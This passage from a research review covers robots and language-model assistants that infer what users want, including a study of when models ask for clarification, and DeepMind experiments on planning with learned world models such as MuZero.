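The ranking of the four pairs follows from the definitions. A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with a literal robot. By definition, a teacher also does at least as well with a literal robot as an ordinary person would. A literal robot is the best partner for an ordinary person, who therefore does at least as well with it as with a pragmatic robot. A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach therefore risks less with a literal robot.

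They then tested both robots on the routes from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. The literal robot identified the safe colours more accurately from the ordinary group's routes, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly better with the teaching group, though that difference could be due to chance. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must differ from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes much better didn't improve its guesses about the colours.

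This is the strongest evidence against the 2017 method, because it comes from real behaviour. But it doesn't test the whole method, because the routes were recordings, so nobody could notice the robot's misunderstanding and correct it, as the person in the kitchen can. A wrong model can also be good enough for the task. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues found in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) that a robot car in a simulated driving task often planned well with false assumptions about how the other driver made decisions, partly because its errors happened to do little harm over short planning horizons.

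In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) replied that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have two blocks left to place. One shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. If the literal robot initially gives the first shape a probability b, seeing the person place a block at the side can raise this to at most 2b / (1 + b). A probability of 0.2 rises to only 0.33, so the robot builds the second shape, and the person can do nothing on that turn to prevent it. A pragmatic robot takes the side block as a signal for the first shape and builds that shape.

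The pragmatic robot can misinterpret people who don't know the code. Someone who wants the second shape has no reason to prefer either position for the next block, so may well start at the side. The robot will then build the wrong shape, the error that Milli and Dragan warned about. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it is still better for people to be able to steer the robot, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, so it remains unclear how quickly real users would learn the code.

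### Assistants based on language models

Researchers now call these games "assistance games" and have begun to apply them to software assistants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that was trained by solving such a game and whose helpfulness ratings were close to a human expert's. Its training still needed a model of how people respond, and the paper notes that the models in earlier work could differ greatly from real behaviour. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to simulate how a user with a given aim would reply. In its tests, the replies come from a different simulated user, so the assistant's model is deliberately imperfect. This is a fairer test than the 2017 kitchen, although the users are still simulated.

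Chatbot users seem to be spelling out less of what they want. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT messages from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among messages that set a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of the drop comes from follow-up messages such as "try again", but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. A user who pastes in an essay without a request may be relying on the assistant to infer an obvious one, though this isn't teaching in the 2017 paper's sense. The messages come from conversations that people chose to share, and the mix of users changed over the two years. Early results suggest that enthusiasts who study prompting are instead becoming more explicit.

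Learning from users' reactions also gives mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback from ordinary conversations improved a model's score on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

An assistant that can't count on being taught needs to notice when its guesses about a user are failing, and ask for clarification. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The models followed building instructions from two speakers who sometimes left out a colour or a number of blocks. The natural guess was always right for one speaker, but wrong for eight of the other's twelve incomplete instructions. A model earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question it asked.

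Guessing therefore earned 10 points per incomplete instruction with the reliable speaker, while asking earned 5. With the unreliable speaker, guessing lost an average of 3.3 points, so asking was clearly better. In a separate test without questions, the models reported less confidence in what they had built for the unreliable speaker. But when they could ask questions, they didn't use this difference well. Their errors included questioning both speakers too often and guessing when they should have asked.

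## Experiments on agents that plan with learned models

Hamrick's experiments gave only modest evidence that people run more simulations when an outcome is hard to predict. At DeepMind, she and her colleagues could build an agent that did this and measure whether the extra simulations helped.

### Deciding how long to think

In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017), an agent steers a simulated spaceship past as many as five planets. The ship has fuel for a single burst of its thrusters and must reach its mothership exactly 11 time steps later. The planets' gravity bends the ship's path, so the agent can't aim straight at the mothership.

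Before firing, the agent can try out bursts in imagination. A part called the controller proposes a burst, and a world model predicts where the ship would end up. A memory stores both, which helps the controller make a better proposal next time. Another part, the manager, decides at each step whether to test the latest proposal or fire. Every test has a price, τ:

total cost = miss + τ × number of imagined trials

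The error is the squared distance between the ship's final position and its target. If each trial adds a penalty of 0.05, for example, five trials add 0.25, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce the error by more than that. Reinforcement learning trains the manager to keep the sum of the error and the penalties low.

The researchers first tested simpler agents that always ran the same number of trials, from none to ten. The table shows the lowest average miss with five planets. A miss of 0.03 or less counts as a bullseye, and the target's outer edge is at 0.15.

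| World model | Average miss |
|---|---|
| None (the agent fires at once) | 0.583 |
| Plain neural network | 0.375 |
| Interaction network | 0.117 |
| The true simulator | 0.068 |

The interaction network, which Battaglia and other colleagues had introduced a year earlier, treats the ship and planets as separate objects and calculates how they affect each other. It came fairly close to the true simulator. Even the plain network, which predicted poorly, was better than no model. The agents with a world model were larger than the one without, but size alone doesn't explain the gain, because they also generally improved with a second trial.

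With one or two planets, running more than two or three trials helped little, while four or five planets required at least five to eight. A fixed number therefore wastes effort on easy scenes or falls short on hard ones. The manager learned to run more trials in harder scenes. Its median total cost was 11% below that of the best fixed-number agent with the interaction network, and 15% below with the true simulator. The comparison is demanding because the fixed-number agent got the best number of trials for each penalty per trial.

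The manager was less successful when it also had to choose between the plain and interaction networks. It usually picked the more reliable one, but only 9% of the trained versions beat the best fixed-number agent. Hamrick and colleagues partly blamed a training term that kept the manager's choices somewhat random, so the manager sometimes kept thinking when it should have fired. The study is good evidence that an agent can learn how long to think, but the task has only one action, so it doesn't test plans with several steps.

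### Building with blocks

Interaction networks are an early form of graph network, a neural network that represents a scene as objects and the relations between them. Battaglia, Hamrick, Victor Bapst and Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez are the first four of 27 authors on a 2018 paper about graph networks. The same year, Hamrick, Battaglia and others published a study in which an agent learned to glue blocks together to steady a tower.

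That agent worked on towers that already existed. Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019), in *Structured agents for physical construction*, had agents design their own structures in a two-dimensional world with gravity. Kimberly Stachenfeld and Battaglia were among the authors, and Hamrick was the last author. There were four tasks:

- **Silhouette:** place blocks so that they match a given outline.
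- **Connecting:** build from the floor up to three targets.
- **Covering:** build a shelter over obstacles without touching them.
- **Covering Hard:** do the same with a limited supply of blocks and more closely packed obstacles.

The agent could make a block sticky, usually for a penalty, and the attempt ended if a block hit an obstacle.

The most successful design represents each object as a node in a graph and links the nodes with edges. The network passes information along the edges several times, so its representation of each block reflects the blocks around it. It then scores possible moves on each edge, such as "put block D on block B, slightly to the left", and the agent takes the highest-scoring move.

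A more conventional agent chooses coordinates, such as "put block D at (5.3, 7.2)", so it has to learn to stack one block on another separately for each part of the scene. An agent that places blocks relative to other blocks can reuse what it has learned.

The best agents that used relative moves earned up to 1.7 times the reward of the best agents that used coordinates, and up to 2.4 times on the hardest scenes. They also built arches and repeated useful arrangements at different heights. The graph network alone doesn't explain these results, because a second agent used the same kind of network but reduced its output to a single summary before choosing a move, and its results were markedly different. Bapst and colleagues suggested that scoring moves directly on the graph's edges better matches the structure of the problem. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison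 doesn't isolate the cause.

The graph agents also coped better with unfamiliar scenes. After training on silhouettes with at most eight targets, they could cover nearly twice as many. In Connecting, the targets were always at the same height during training. When the researchers put them at different heights, the best graph agents' reward fell only slightly, while the other agents' reward dropped almost to zero.

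On the hardest scenes, planning raised the median reward from 2.17 to 2.72 out of 3 in Connecting and from 3.60 to 4.61 in Covering Hard. It worked only in combination with learning, since an agent that planned with 1,000 simulated steps but had no learned preferences did poorly. These agents planned with the true simulator, so the study shows what planning can add when an agent's predictions are perfect. Learned world models had mixed success.

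### Where planning helps MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns its own world model. The model predicts only what matters for choosing a move: the reward, the value of a position (how much reward is likely to follow) and the actions worth considering. It doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like.

MuZero plans by building a tree of possible futures. In each simulation, it follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches one it hasn't tried, predicts the result and updates its estimates for every action along the way. After a set number of simulations, it chooses an action, favouring those it explored most. Training then adjusts the policy, the network that suggests actions, to imitate the results of the search.

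Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, distinguished background planning, which uses a world model to train a policy, from decision-time planning, which uses it to choose the next action. MuZero does both, so you can't tell from its overall performance which one matters. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated their effects by removing search from different parts of the agent. The last author, Théophane Weber, had also worked with Hamrick, Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Battaglia on combining search with learning.

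Hamrick and her colleagues tested five versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated bodies that had to run or stand. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained agent and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks only one step ahead, during training) | 46.7% |
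| To give the policy better targets to imitate | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

The two uses in training each added about 20 percentage points, and together they added nearly 44, so they seem to help in different ways. The policy learns from better targets which action to prefer in a given situation. Better actions take the agent into situations it would otherwise rarely reach, so it learns from more useful experience.

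Searching after training added only about ten points, probably because the policy is trained to imitate the search and so already makes many of the same choices by the end. In contrast, search after training helped a lot in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. In her 2023 talk, Hamrick said that the limited value of planning in the moment had gone against her team's intuitions.

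Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. When trained agents ran 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, their median score fell 4.7 points below the usual level, possibly because small prediction errors built up over long simulated sequences.

Replacing the learned model with the true simulator typically raised scores by only about two points, so prediction errors weren't the only problem. The researchers also tried breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn instead of following the policy's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. MuZero learns values mostly for situations that its policy leads to, so its estimates elsewhere can be badly wrong. Breadth-first search then picks an action because its value was overestimated.

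The same weakness showed up when agents that had learned a simplified Pac-Man on 5, 10 or 100 mazes played on new ones. Searching with the true simulator helped a little, but scores levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search can't make up for a policy and values that don't work in a new setting, and that an agent whose policy and values do work there may not need a world model.

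Hamrick and her coauthors also suspected that popular tests require less reasoning than they seem to. Most of their experiments trained and tested an agent on the same task, which gives the policy time to learn nearly everything the search finds. Those experiments therefore don't show how useful planning is when the task changes.

### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, examined two kinds of change an agent can face, a new level with the same goal and a different task. Weber and Hamrick were the last two authors.

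To test agents on new levels, the researchers used Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels generated by a program. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played others. The maximum score is 1. The baseline, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action without planning.

| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a world model | 0.45 |
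| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to recognize which frames follow each other | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own later internal states | 0.64 |

The agent in the second row never plans with its model. Learning to predict alone closed 0.09 of the 0.14 gap between Q-learning and MuZero, presumably because it gave the agent a better internal description of the game.

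The agents in the last three rows also use self-supervision, which is extra training on predictions that the agent can check against its own experience, without any reward. This seems to correct a weakness in MuZero's model. In a maze game called Chaser, the ordinary model's predictions lost the character's exact position after several steps, while those of the version trained to reconstruct images stayed accurate. Self-supervision barely helped agents trained on only ten levels, but it made a large difference with 100 or more.

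To test MuZero on new tasks, the researchers used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs actions such as opening a drawer. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 77.2% of attempts at those tasks and 17.7% at new ones. It still did better on new tasks than Q-learning, which succeeded in 6.8% of attempts after training on ten tasks and 10.8% after training on 45. Image reconstruction, which had helped on new levels, made almost no difference in Meta-World.

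Further training on the new tasks closed most of the gap, and both kinds of agent learned faster than agents that started from scratch. But in the 45-task version, Q-learning ended at 78.1% and MuZero at 76.7%, so the world model gave no lasting advantage. Anand and colleagues suggested that because MuZero had gathered its experience while pursuing the training tasks, its model might be inaccurate elsewhere and might include only the details those tasks required. They also suggested that the agent had to discover what the new task rewarded, which a good model of the arm's movements doesn't reveal.

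In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), Walker, Vértes and colleagues tried to fix the first problem by letting agents explore before they had a task. The agents received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, then trained on the tasks. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, a MuZero agent that had explored scored 16.4, against 4.4 for one that started from scratch and 50.5 for human experts. The first agent had explored for 150 million steps, while both agents trained on the task itself for one million. Exploration without a world model helped much less. The researchers also reset parts of the agent before task training and found that the policy and the world model had both carried over useful knowledge.

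In Meta-World, exploration gave only a small advantage early in training. The new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, and Walker and colleagues suspected that knowing how the arm moves wasn't enough.

### The gap between agents and people

Hamrick had anticipated some of these difficulties in her 2019 review. She argued that people get a lot out of a few simulations that are incomplete and sometimes badly wrong, whereas most planning methods needed many runs of a fairly accurate model. People also use the same general knowledge for many purposes, while researchers usually trained a separate model for each task or for a few related tasks. Finally, people can imagine situations far from anything they have experienced, and Hamrick gave the example of asking what would happen if blueberries replaced the Earth.

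The later experiments made limited progress on the first point. MuZero learned well in Ms. Pac-Man with two simulations per move, although most other tasks needed more. The experiments made less progress on the other two points, as the Meta-World results show.

Planning now requires much less computation than it did then. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes RP1, a planner that learns to improve a sequence of actions by running it through a world model. It matched or beat the strongest existing planners in three domains with nine runs per decision, while the strongest competitor needed 9,000. Like the spaceship's controller, RP1 learns to improve its proposals, but it also uses calculations of how a small change to each action would alter the predicted result, an addition that Hamrick and her coauthors proposed in 2017.

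Better training of the world model can also make planning faster. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) noted that a model learns to predict the next state, but a planner uses it to find a whole sequence of actions. They created extra training data to narrow this gap. A gradient-based planner then matched or outperformed a standard trial-and-error method in a tenth of the time.

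These systems often receive their goal only after training, so they have no policy trained for the task. Planning at decision time therefore matters more for them than it did for MuZero. But according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), this kind of planning is vulnerable to the model's errors at every step.

A planner can rank its options correctly even if its predictions are somewhat off, so errors that change the ranking matter more than others. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) gives examples in which the physics changes after training and the old model ranks the worse of two plans higher. Updating the model while the agent is in use restores the correct ranking. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) similarly reports that prediction error is a poorer guide to gains in planning than a measure designed around decisions.

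Generalization remains a hard problem. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that several kinds of world model consistently failed to handle new combinations of familiar situations and actions. For example, a model trained on a task called Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T, even though each movement and situation that Avoid-T required was familiar on its own.
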